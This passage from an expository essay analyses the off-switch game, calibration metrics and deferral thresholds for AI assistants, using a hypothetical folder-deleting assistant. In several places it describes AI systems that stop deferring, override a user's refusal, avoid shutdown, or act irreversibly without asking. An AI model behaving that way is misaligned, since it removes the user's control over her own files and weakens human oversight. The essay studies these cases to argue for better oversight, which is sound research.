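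Neither quantity can be negative, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot never loses by waiting for a human who judges correctly, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even for a very confident robot, though the gain may be tiny. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant called Rob, who is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. If Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and waiting is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and waiting 40.5, so asking Alice isn't worthwhile if doing so loses more than 0.5 in value.

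The gain from waiting is an example of the *value of information*. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision if the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's response whether U is positive or negative.

The human's response is useful only because it depends on U. If the human let the action go ahead with a fixed probability p, regardless of U, waiting would be worth p × E[U]. That lies between 0 and E[U], so the robot could always do at least as well by acting or switching itself off. The robot therefore has a reason to keep an off switch that a sensible person controls, but not one that trips at random.

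### Three assistants

In the original game, waiting has no penalty. Now suppose each question takes 1 unit of the user's time, the user still judges correctly, and three assistants are available.

- The *selective* assistant checks for backups. It puts the risk of harm at 0% for folders that have one and 10% for the rest.
- The *uniform* assistant can't check, and gives every folder the average risk of 5%.
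- The *overconfident* assistant gives every folder a risk of 0.1%.

Each assistant chooses the option with the highest expected value according to its own probabilities. For a folder with a backup, deleting is worth 10 and asking is worth 9, so the selective assistant deletes it. For a folder without one, deleting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so it asks. It averages 9. The uniform assistant always asks and averages 8.5. The overconfident assistant believes that deleting is worth 9.89 and asking is worth 8.99, so it never asks and averages 4.5.

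| Assistant | Behaviour | Average value | Regret | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Asks about folders without a backup | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.0450 |
| Uniform | Always asks | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Overconfident | Never asks | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.049 | 0.0499 |

Regret here is the shortfall from the selective assistant, which makes the best use of the information available.

The uniform and overconfident assistants both rank deleting a folder above leaving it alone, for every folder, so a test of that ranking can't distinguish them, although one earns nearly twice as much as the other. If the test included asking as an option, the two assistants would rank the options differently. But where asking should rank depends on the probability and size of the harm, and an ordering of the outcomes contains neither.

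Calibration distinguishes the overconfident assistant, whose stated risk is a fiftieth of the true risk, from the selective and uniform assistants. It can't distinguish those two from each other, because both are perfectly calibrated. The selective assistant's risk estimates are more refined, which here saves the user half of the questions.

The usual summary figures also barely reflect how much overconfidence reduces value. The overconfident assistant's ECE of 0.049 would have passed the 0.05 cut-off that *RewardUQ* used to screen its reward models. The Brier score ranks the assistants correctly, but the gap between the selective and uniform assistants is about as large as the gap between the uniform and overconfident ones, even though the corresponding differences in value are 0.5 and 4. Both measures treat the difference between 0.1% and 5% as small, but the decision depends heavily on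 it.

Regret measures all of these differences in proportion to how much they hurt the user, but to calculate it, an evaluator must know how often wrong deletions happen and how much harm they do. A short trial may not reveal either. With 20 randomly chosen folders, there is a 36% chance that none contains anything the user needs. In that case, the overconfident assistant scores best of the three, because it never took up the user's time with a question.

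### When the risk is high enough to ask

Let p be the probability that deleting a folder does harm. Then

$$\text{ask: } 10(1-p)-1 \qquad\qquad \text{delete: } 10(1-p)-100p$$

Asking is better than deleting without asking when 100p is greater than 1, so the assistant should ask when the risk of harm exceeds 1%. The benefit of 10 doesn't affect this threshold because the assistant gets it either way if the deletion is harmless. Above a risk of 90%, the assistant should leave the folder alone without asking, because the user would nearly always refuse.

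For other cases, the lower threshold is the penalty for asking divided by the size of the harm. Suppose the penalty is 1. If a wrong deletion would destroy the only copy of a thesis, an outcome valued at −10,000, the assistant should ask whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the worst outcome is a nuisance valued at −5, it should ask only when the risk exceeds 20%.

The rule therefore needs a risk estimate that is accurate near the threshold and an estimate of how bad the harm is compared with asking a question. An error in the estimated harm shifts the threshold by the same factor. If an assistant values a lost folder at −10 instead of −100, its threshold for asking rises from 1% to 10%, so it will delete folders at a 5% risk without asking, even if its probabilities are perfect.

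By contrast, errors in probability far from the threshold may do no damage. An assistant that puts the risk at 30% when it is 10% still correctly asks the human, whereas one that puts it at 0.5% when it is 2% wrongly goes ahead. Average calibration error can't distinguish these mistakes, so developers have to test the stated risks near the threshold.

The value of refinement depends on the penalty for asking. If there were no penalty, the selective and uniform assistants would both average 9.5. If the penalty were 6 per question, the uniform assistant would stop asking and average 4.5, while the selective one would still ask about folders without a backup and average 6.5.

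### Humans who make mistakes

People don't always judge correctly. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whatever the folder contains. She then refuses a share e of the harmless deletions and approves a share e of the harmful ones. For the uniform assistant, asking is worth

$$9.5(1-e)-5e-1=8.5-14.5e$$

Deleting without asking is worth 4.5, so asking is better while the user's error rate e is below 4/14.5, or about 28%. Error rates below that still raise the risk at which asking becomes worthwhile. If the user is wrong 10% of the time, that risk threshold rises from 1% to 2.2%.

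The selective assistant can tolerate a less reliable user. For folders without a backup, asking is worth 8 − 19e and the best alternative is to leave them alone, so it keeps asking until the user's error rate, e, reaches 42%. If the user is wrong 30% of the time, the uniform assistant stops asking and deletes everything, as the overconfident one does, but the selective assistant still asks about the risky half. So a system that is well calibrated on average may stop deferring to a fallible person.

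A fixed error rate is only one model of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means a less reliable human. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, for a comparison between the action and switching off. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

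$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(\text{correction})$$

A correction is a human decision that goes against what the robot would have done alone. The product |μ| × Pr(correction) is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were equally frequent but random. In the other product, σ² measures the robot's uncertainty, and π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value. So the robot gains by waiting when it has much to learn and the human's decision is informative.

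Suppose μ and σ are both 4, so the robot expects the action to be good but sees a 16% chance that it is harmful. If the human never errs, σ²E[π′] is 0.97 and |μ| × Pr(correction) is 0.63, so waiting gains about 0.33. If the human decides by coin toss, the slope π′ is zero and corrections happen half the time, so waiting loses 4 × 0.5 = 2.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, reduce this condition to a simple threshold. Under the same assumptions, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

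$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With μ and σ at 4, the robot should wait as long as β is at most 2. A human with β = 2 would allow an action worth −4 about 12% of the time and one worth −10 less than 1% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues also show that several systems may fail to defer as a group even if each would defer on its own. In their model, this can happen when the systems' actions interact, but not when the values of the actions are simply added together.

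If the robot is certain about U, σ is zero and only the loss remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot has no reason to wait unless the human decides perfectly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several other models of human error, and recommends against building systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. Uncertainty is necessary for deference in these models, but not sufficient. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the human lacks information that the robot has, the robot may sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational.

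### Any belief and any pattern of error

The normal distribution fits the folders poorly, because nearly all deletions are worth +10 and a few are worth −100. The assumption about human error is also optimistic for rare disasters. It implies that a user who occasionally misjudges a minor action will almost never approve a disastrous one. But a user who doesn't recognise a folder's name may approve its deletion however important the contents are.

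Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. They treat an error-prone human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goals. With only two choices, this covers every possible mistake, because a wrong choice is always the one that someone with opposite goals would make. The value of waiting then depends on five numbers:

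$$\text{value of waiting}=p_+\,r_+\,u_+ \;+\; p_-\,(1-r_-)\,u_-$$

Here p₊ is the probability that the action is good, and p₋ is 1 − p₊. The average value is u₊ for good actions and u₋ for harmful ones. The human decides correctly with probability r₊ if the action is good and r₋ if it is harmful. (The theorem as printed has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof has the right term.) Acting at once beats waiting when

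$$p_+\,(1-r_+)\,u_+ \;>\; p_-\,r_-\,|u_-|$$

The left side is the benefit the human would wrongly block, and the right side is the harm the human would prevent. If asking the human causes a loss, that loss also goes on the left side.

Under the formula, whether to ask also depends on which kind of mistake the user makes. If she approves every harmless deletion but also some harmful ones, the uniform assistant should still ask as long as she catches more than 20% of the harmful ones, because preventing a fifth of an expected harm of 5 makes up for the burden of the question. If she catches every harmful deletion but also refuses some harmless ones, asking stops being worthwhile once she refuses more than 42% of the harmless ones. A user who approves almost everything can therefore still be worth asking.

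In the extreme case, the human has no useful judgement to offer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason, so it would be irresponsible to provide the button.

### Hearing an answer and obeying it

Good's theorem concerns a decision-maker that learns something and then chooses freely, whereas the robot in the off-switch game commits to following the human's answer. This difference has no effect when the human is always right, but Neth shows that it matters whenever the answer might be misleading.

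In the version of the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure, waiting gains only 0.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her real preference more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking than to obey her answer. At an error rate of 2%, booking at once is worth 40 and obeying is worth slightly less. Listening to her answer and then deciding is also worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

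The overconfident assistant behaves the same way if developers force it to ask about every folder. Suppose it knows that the user is wrong 10% of the time, and she refuses a deletion. Its estimate of the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, but it calculates that deleting the folder is still worth about 9 and concludes that she has probably made a mistake. Making such a system ask more questions protects the user only if her answers are binding.

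Neth also doubts that advanced systems would always value information. A system that gives extra weight to worst cases can rationally avoid free information because it might be misleading, and so can a system that works with ranges of probabilities instead of single ones. Good's theorem also assumes the system is certain that it will update correctly, but exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a system that understands itself as a physical machine should allow for errors in its own reasoning. These objections defeat the claim that uncertainty *guarantees* deference, but they are weaker against the claim that it usually encourages deference, which is all the folder example relies on.

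### How uncertain a machine should be

A machine is more likely to wait for a human when it is more uncertain, so a developer might try to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in simulation. They drew customers from a population in which U is normally distributed and gave the robot a noisy estimate of each customer's value. A developer can make the robot more uncertain by having it treat the estimate as noisier than it is.

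The robot's incentive to wait rose with its uncertainty, but the value it produced peaked where its uncertainty matched that of the correct *posterior*, the belief reached by combining the prior information with the estimate by the rules of probability. Beyond that point, value fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that is too unsure can't tell which action to propose. The paper concludes that overconfident machines will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective.

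This is the best theoretical argument for judging deferring systems by their uncertainty. It supports refinement as well as calibration, because the correct posterior uses all the available evidence.

Overstating and understating risk can also do different amounts of harm. In the folder example, the uniform assistant would behave identically and still average 8.5 if it stated a risk of 50% instead of 5%. It would become useless only above 90%, where it would leave every folder alone. If it understated the risk as 0.1%, it would lose 4 points per folder. When asking takes little effort and mistakes are serious, moderate underconfidence is the safer error. It becomes less safe if people get so many questions that they stop reading them, because their error rate then rises with the number of questions.

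### Deference as a matter of authority

So far, the user's "no" has counted only as evidence that a deletion would be harmful, and as weaker evidence the more often she is wrong. On an opposing view, the main reason to obey her is that the files are hers, and the assistant owes her deference regardless of the expected value of deferring.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about authority between people. Raz's central question in *The Problem of Authority* is what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *normal justification thesis*, is that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. The off-switch game uses much the same reasoning. The robot's reasons are the human's interests, and it defers because deferring serves those interests better.

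Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that these are reasons of the wrong kind. Advice can be worth following without giving the adviser any right to be obeyed. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". In a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, Estlund answers the suggestion that economists should get extra votes because they know more about policy with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same reply applies to an assistant that judges folders better than their owner does.

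Instrumental theories like Raz's are one account of where authority comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes theories that appeal to consent, to principles the subjects accept, to ties like those of family and friendship, or to democracy. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that people who have authorised a government have less of a complaint when it makes honest mistakes, and that if someone has a right to govern, others have a duty not to resist or interfere. If something similar holds for the user and her files, she is entitled to make mistakes about them.

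The two views disagree about a user who is wrong 30% of the time. By expected value, the uniform assistant should stop asking her and delete the folders, but on the authority view, her poor judgement doesn't give it permission to do so. The views agree about the toddler for different reasons. By expected value, the reason is that the toddler judges badly, whereas a defender of authority can say that the parents are in charge of the journey. These explanations lead to different answers when an adult passenger wants to stop the car for a silly reason. Most people would probably say that the car should stop as soon as it safely can.

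In the off-switch game, the gain from waiting for a human's decision shrinks towards zero as the machine becomes more certain of what people want. A sufficiently well-informed machine would therefore have almost no reason to defer, and none if people sometimes err. But if machines should defer because people have the authority to decide, that reason applies however well informed the machine is.

This question became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejected the idea. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security.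 His argument is about who has the authority to decide, since it would apply even if the machines made better decisions.

Anthropic's document on the intended character of its Claude models combines the two views. It justifies accepting human correction by expected gains and losses. Deference loses little if a model has good values, and it may prevent a disaster if the model has bad values that nobody has detected. But Anthropic wants the model to defer whether or not it accepts this argument. The model owes this deference only to people with legitimate control over it, not to someone who has stolen it. It may also openly refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, as long as it doesn't use deception or sabotage to resist being stopped.

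A reasonable response to overconfidence is to justify a rule by its consequences and then follow it without recalculating. The overconfident assistant would wrongly conclude from its own figures that deferring is pointless. A system that rechecks the case for deference every time relies on the same judgement that the human is there to correct.

The authority view also leaves open who is in charge when a folder belongs to several people who disagree, and how often the assistant should ask. A user with full authority over her files may still not want to be asked about every folder that has a backup, and she could use that authority to tell the assistant to ask only when the risk is above 1%.

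The off-switch game makes the conflict look sharper than it is because it treats acting without asking and disabling the off switch as the same move, though in practice they can be separate. Expected value is a sensible guide to when a system should interrupt someone with a question, while authority is the better basis for requiring it to always stop when that person tells it to. The two requirements can't be separated when an action is irreversible, because after a deletion without a backup the user has nothing left to stop. If the assistant instead moved folders to online storage, and restoring one meant a loss of 2 units for the user, the threshold for asking would rise from 1% to 50%, and she could still overrule it afterwards.

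## Checking a deferral threshold before relying on it

The folder-deleting assistant should ask its user whenever the risk of harm exceeds 1%. Before relying on that rule, a developer has to check the assistant's risk estimates, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the wrong test for this. The overconfident assistant, which estimates a 5% risk as 0.1%, never asks, yet its ECE is only 0.049 and would pass a cutoff of 0.05.

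An ECE cutoff of 0.05 allows an error five times as large as the threshold. A tighter cutoff gives only limited protection, because ECE is an average and can stay low when a few estimates are badly wrong. Suppose another assistant states the right risk for 95% of folders and 0.1% for the other 5%, whose true risk is 10%. Its ECE is 0.05 × 0.099, or about 0.005, but it deletes the misjudged folders without asking and loses 9 points on each.

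A large calibration error can also be harmless. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%. Half of the days have a forecast of 40%, and it rains on 20% of them. The other half have a forecast of 60%, and it rains on 80% of them. The ECE is 0.2, but correcting the forecasts to 20% and 80% would not change any of the person's choices.

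### Why calibrated forecasts leave no regret

Suppose someone always does what would be best if the forecast were correct. If the forecasts are calibrated, harm occurs in 5% of the cases with a stated risk of 5%, so the person already takes the best single action for that group. The same holds for every other stated risk, so no fixed rule of the form "when the forecast is 5%, act as if it were 10%" can raise the average payoff.

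The gain from the best such rule is called *swap regret*. Over T cases with actions a and outcomes θ, it is

$$\text{swap regret}=\frac{1}{T}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U(\sigma(a_t),\theta_t)-U(a_t,\theta_t)\big]$$

where U is the payoff and σ is a rule that replaces each action with another. The overconfident assistant has a swap regret of 4, because replacing "delete" with "ask" throughout would raise its average from 4.5 to 8.5. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra observed in the 1990s that the link runs both ways: forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has swap regret, whatever their payoffs.

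Swap regret is a narrower kind of regret than the shortfall from the best policy. The uniform assistant has no swap regret, because its figure of 5% is correct and no rule based on that figure can separate folders with backups from the rest. It still earns 0.5 less than the selective assistant, which has better information.

### Calibration measures built on decisions

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so researchers have proposed measures of how much the remaining error matters to people who act on the forecasts.

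Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start from a list of loss functions, one for each kind of decision-maker that the forecaster wants to serve. Forecasts are *decision calibrated* for the list if, for every loss ℓ on it and every decision rule δ that is optimal for some loss on it,

$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y\sim\hat p(X)}\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]=\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p^*(X)}\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

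The left side is the average loss that the forecasts p̂ predict, and the right side is the average loss under the true probabilities p\*. Decision-makers whose losses are on the list then get two guarantees. They can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss on the list, and they know their average loss in advance. The overconfident assistant lacks the second guarantee, because it predicts an average value of 9.89 from deleting and gets 4.5. Knowing the loss in advance matters most when outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up all its patients.

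Zhao and colleagues also show which decision-makers the older definitions of calibration suit. Confidence calibration looks only at the probability of the most likely answer. It is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either answer or say "I don't know", with a loss of 1 for any wrong answer and a fixed smaller loss for abstaining. Abstaining is a form of deferral, so confidence calibration is enough for a deferring system whose mistakes are all equally bad. It isn't enough for an assistant whose mistakes range from a nuisance to a lost thesis. Full calibration would cover every loss, but the data it requires grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. The problem becomes manageable if calibration only has to cover decisions with a limited number of actions, and a deferring system usually has only a few.

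U-calibration doesn't require a list of users' payoffs. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares each user's payoff with what that user would have earned from the best single forecast, repeated every time. Low U-calibration error means that no user with bounded payoffs does much worse than that. The paper proves that optimising one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee this for every user.

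The comparison is a weak test, however. In an example from Hu and Wu, an event happens half the time, and the forecast is 75% whenever it happens and 25% whenever it doesn't. The U-calibration error is zero because every user does at least as well with these forecasts as with a constant 50%. But if the event is harm and the threshold for asking is 1%, the system asks every time, and half of its questions are about cases that turn out to be harmless.

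Hu and Wu therefore compare each user's payoff with what the same forecasts would have earned after correction to the true frequencies. Their *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2\le \text{CDL}\le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

and that the loss grows in proportion to the range of payoffs. For the folders, payoffs run from −100 to 10, a range of 110. An ECE of 0.049 therefore guarantees only that miscalibration loses at most 2 × 0.049 × 110, or 10.8 points per folder, although even the uniform assistant earns only 8.5. The actual loss is 4. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 points from ECE alone, a developer would need an ECE of about 0.0005.

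| Measure | Who it covers | What a value of zero guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Decision calibration error | Decision-makers on a chosen list | Correct predicted losses, and no gain from another listed rule |
| U-calibration error | Anyone with bounded payoffs | At least as good as the best constant forecast |
| CDL | Anyone with bounded payoffs | No gain from any fixed reinterpretation |
| ECE | Anyone with bounded payoffs | The same as CDL, but small values overstate or understate the loss |

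Developers also have to estimate these quantities from data. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that no method can reliably estimate ECE in general when forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, because hardly any two cases share the same forecast. CDL has the same problem. They propose the *cutoff calibration error*, which looks at ranges of forecasts f instead of single values:

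$$\Delta_{\text{cutoff}}=\sup_{I}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)\,\mathbf{1}\{f\in I\}\big]\Big|$$

Here Y is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and I is any interval. Someone who acts on a threshold loses at most twice this error compared with the best reinterpretation that keeps the forecasts in order. That restriction is reasonable, since it makes no sense to ask about a folder when the risk is 2% but not when it is 20%. Rossellini and colleagues also give an example where Platt scaling fails to control this error even with unlimited data. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes, has a finite-sample guarantee on this error.

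Cutoff calibration error can be estimated, but it doesn't solve the problem of scale. All of the overconfident assistant's forecasts fall in one interval, so its error is again 0.049. A developer with one deferral rule in mind can test that rule directly and doesn't need a guarantee for every possible user.

### How many cases a test needs

The direct test is to collect cases that the system would handle alone and count how often harm follows. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in N independent cases would be 0.99^N. This falls below 5% at N = 299, so it takes about 300 cases without harm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below a 1% threshold. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed is three divided by the threshold.

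| Worst outcome, if a question loses 1 point | Threshold | Cases needed with no harm | Cases needed with one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuisance (−5) | 20% | 14 | 22 |
| A lost folder (−100) | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| A lost thesis (−10,000) | 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

The overconfident assistant has almost no chance of passing the test for folders, but good systems often fail it too. A system with a true harm rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without harm, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A developer who expects a rate close to the threshold needs a much larger sample and a test that allows a few harmful cases.

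The number of cases needed also depends on the statistical method. The figures above use the exact binomial formula, which works when each case is either harmful or not. A common alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, works for any bounded loss but ignores how little the outcomes vary, so it would require nearly 15,000 cases without harm to establish the same 1%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested three such bounds on 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and error target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them and the best alternative certified 80.

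Trying several thresholds on the same data also raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. With 20 candidates, the simplest correction is to test each at 0.25% instead of 5%, which doubles the number of cases needed to about 600. Kotte avoids the correction by testing the most cautious threshold first, then the next, and stopping at the first failure. This order also suits a new assistant, which can begin by asking about nearly everything.

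All of these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets thresholds for the actions of software agents, warns that items from the same episode may be correlated, so counting them separately can overstate the sample size. Three hundred folders from one careful user may reveal little about anyone else. The conservative solution is to count one case per episode or per person.

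### The cases the system would not refer

An error in the stated risk does the most harm when it keeps a case from reaching a human, so the 300 cases must be ones the system would not refer. If the system refers 90% of folders, a developer needs about 3,000 folders to find 300 such cases.

These are also the cases nobody looks at in normal use, so their outcomes are often missing. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a system that checks every answer, including the ones it withholds, and updates its threshold as it goes. That works if a program can check the answers, as with code. Where only people can judge, someone has to review a random sample of the cases the system handled alone, which takes up some of the time deferral was meant to save.

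Kotte uses *conformal risk control*, a family of methods that choose a threshold from held-out cases so that the average loss stays below a target α. The guarantee covers only the cases that the system answers. If the average loss without any referrals is μ and the worst loss in a single case is M, every such system has to refer at least a share

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}$$

of its cases. For the folders, with harm counted as 1, μ is 5% and α is 1%, so even a system that could identify harmful folders perfectly would have to refer 4% of them. The selective assistant has to refer half, because its information is less precise. On a set of factual questions that the language models got wrong 80% of the time, a 10% error target meant referring at least 78%.

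The average risk among unreferred cases can be low even when some of them should have been referred. Suppose 95% of them carry no risk and 5% carry a risk of 15%. The average is 0.75%, so the system meets the 1% target, but it should have referred that 5%. Developers can partly address this by separately testing the cases just below the threshold and each kind of case. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* gives each kind of field in an agent's action its own threshold and risk limit. In medicine, *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) warns that a small overall calibration error can hide errors that make abstention harmful for patients with under-represented conditions.

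The test cases must also occur in the same proportions as they do in use. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. If spans above 6 metres are unsafe, the engineer would wrongly conclude from the average that the bridge is safe. Someone who can see the supports could still use the short spans, just as a user can benefit from an unreliable system that shows where it is reliable.

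Even a correctly chosen threshold can fail on new data. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another whose average error exceeded the target, the system exceeded the target error in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each observed outcome didn't help in these cases, though it did help when the data changed gradually. A stricter monitor with access to all the outcomes certified none of the 16, which was correct but means the system must defer every decision.

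### Thresholds for agents that hand over steps

An agent takes many actions in a row, and each one affects what it faces next. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) studied agents in which a small language model acts by default and hands over uncertain steps to a larger, more expensive one. They measured uncertainty by how low a probability the small model assigned to the words of its chosen action. Then they ran the small model alone on 100 practice episodes and picked the threshold that would have led to about five hand-overs per episode. This threshold reflects a budget for calls to the large model and doesn't account for the harm of a wrong step.

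In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% of 400 tasks alone and 80.8% when it could hand over steps to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%. The combination used GPT-5.2 for about 15% of the steps and cost $16 in total instead of $45.

Much of the gain came from simply using a better model for some steps. Handing over steps at random raised the success rate to 77.0%, so choosing them by uncertainty accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The uncertainty signal is also fairly weak. When another model labelled individual steps as good or bad, a randomly chosen bad step had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen good one only 68% of the time. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, Qwen3-80B with hand-overs reached 95.0%, short of GPT-5.2's 99.0%.

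A known fault of the method is that handing over a step changes the situations that follow. With the threshold set for five hand-overs per episode, the agents in ALFWorld made only 2.9 to 3.7 on average. In the practice runs, the small model got into confusing situations and became more uncertain, while in the real runs the large model's help presumably kept it out of many of them. Piatrashyn and colleagues consider the discrepancy mild, and here it saved money. But a threshold tested without hand-overs has not been tested under the conditions it will be used in.

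In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) correct this by running the held-out episodes at each candidate threshold with hand-overs switched on. They accept only candidates that pass two statistical tests, one for a minimum success rate and one for a maximum share of steps handed over. If new episodes resemble the held-out ones, the chosen settings meet both limits with 90% confidence. The experiments also showed signs that longer reasoning made the small model overconfident in poor actions, which reduced hand-overs. Their method therefore stops the reasoning once the model has settled on an action.

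Such guarantees are still far from what a safety decision requires. In the household robot experiment, the guarantee was a success rate of at least 52%, based on about 150 held-out episodes. Even if all 150 episodes had succeeded, they would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 2%. If no candidate passes, the small model acts alone. That default is sensible when the main concern is the price of calls to a larger model, but a system meant to prevent harm should instead refer everything.

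Developers who use human supervisors should also test a threshold with the hand-overs happening, count final outcomes, and check the number of referrals as well as the harm. But both systems always accept the larger model's action, and a person's error rate, unlike a larger model's, can rise with the number of questions. Each candidate threshold therefore needs its own trial with people. Testing twenty candidates for 600 episodes each would take 12,000 supervised episodes, which is another reason to start from the most cautious threshold and test only a few.

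Hand-overs can also come too late. In ALFWorld, most came late in the episodes, after the small model had already gone wrong. A larger model can often still rescue a household task at that point, but a human can't rescue the task if the assistant first asks for help after deleting the wrong folder.

### When the human's errors vary from case to case

Telling people that a machine is unsure can affect their judgement. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. A developer who assumes that people judge referred cases as well as ordinary ones may therefore overestimate the benefit of deferring.

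People are also better at some cases than at others. *Learning to defer* is the field that trains systems to take this into account. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer a case x exactly when

$$P(\text{human is right}\mid x)>\max_{y}P(y\mid x)$$

where the right side is the probability of the machine's best answer. Calibrated machine confidence supplies only that side.

Suppose the uniform assistant's user recognises half of her folders and is wrong about 2% of those. The other half have cryptic names, and she is wrong about 45% of them. Her average error rate is 23.5%, below the 28% at which asking stops being worthwhile. An assistant that knows only this average therefore always asks, and scores 5.1 per folder. One that asks only about the folders she recognises scores 6.4. Both assistants state the same correct risk of 5%. By expected value, the second should delete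 the cryptic folders without asking, though showing her their contents first would probably work better still.

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point. Even if the human and the machine are each calibrated, the rule that divides the work between them must be accurate enough to locate the cases where each is better. The more expert the human is, the finer the distinctions the rule must draw. If the human relies on information that the system can't observe, the rule may never become accurate enough, however much data the developer collects. For example, the user may remember emailing a folder's contents to a colleague, and the assistant can't know which questions that memory lets her answer.

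One way to decide when a machine should defer is to estimate its expected loss on each case. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this for image classifiers. Calculating the loss from estimated probabilities of each possible answer usually worked better than training a model to predict the loss directly. For the weakest classifier, the average error was 0.28 with the best set of probabilities and 1.09 with the best direct prediction. Platt scaling those same probabilities increased the error to 1.71, so a standard calibration correction can make case-by-case estimates worse. Both methods estimate only the machine's loss, and a deferral rule also needs an estimate of the human's loss.

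Calibrated confidence may also not be enough when the human makes the final decision. Nalisnick and colleagues review user studies in which people saw a machine's answer and its confidence. In one, people did better when the displayed confidence was deliberately skewed. In another, seeing the confidence helped whether or not it was calibrated. A theoretical explanation is that people combine the machine's confidence with their own knowledge, so the machine's confidence needs to be calibrated separately for cases where they feel sure and cases where they don't. A developer could collect the data for this by asking users how confident they are in each answer, although people are usually poor at judging their own confidence.

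## Deferring when the model of human values is wrong

A system that defers because it is uncertain can only be uncertain about the possibilities its designer included. If the truth isn't among them, the system can become confident of something false and lose its reason to defer.

Suppose a developer lets the folder-deleting assistant consider two hypotheses, that 0.1% of deletions do harm or that 0.5% do. It starts out thinking them equally likely. It then learns the outcomes of 100 deletions, five of which did harm. By the rules of probability, this evidence favours the second hypothesis by a factor of

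$$\left(\frac{0.005}{0.001}\right)^{5}\times\left(\frac{0.995}{0.999}\right)^{95}\approx 2{,}135$$

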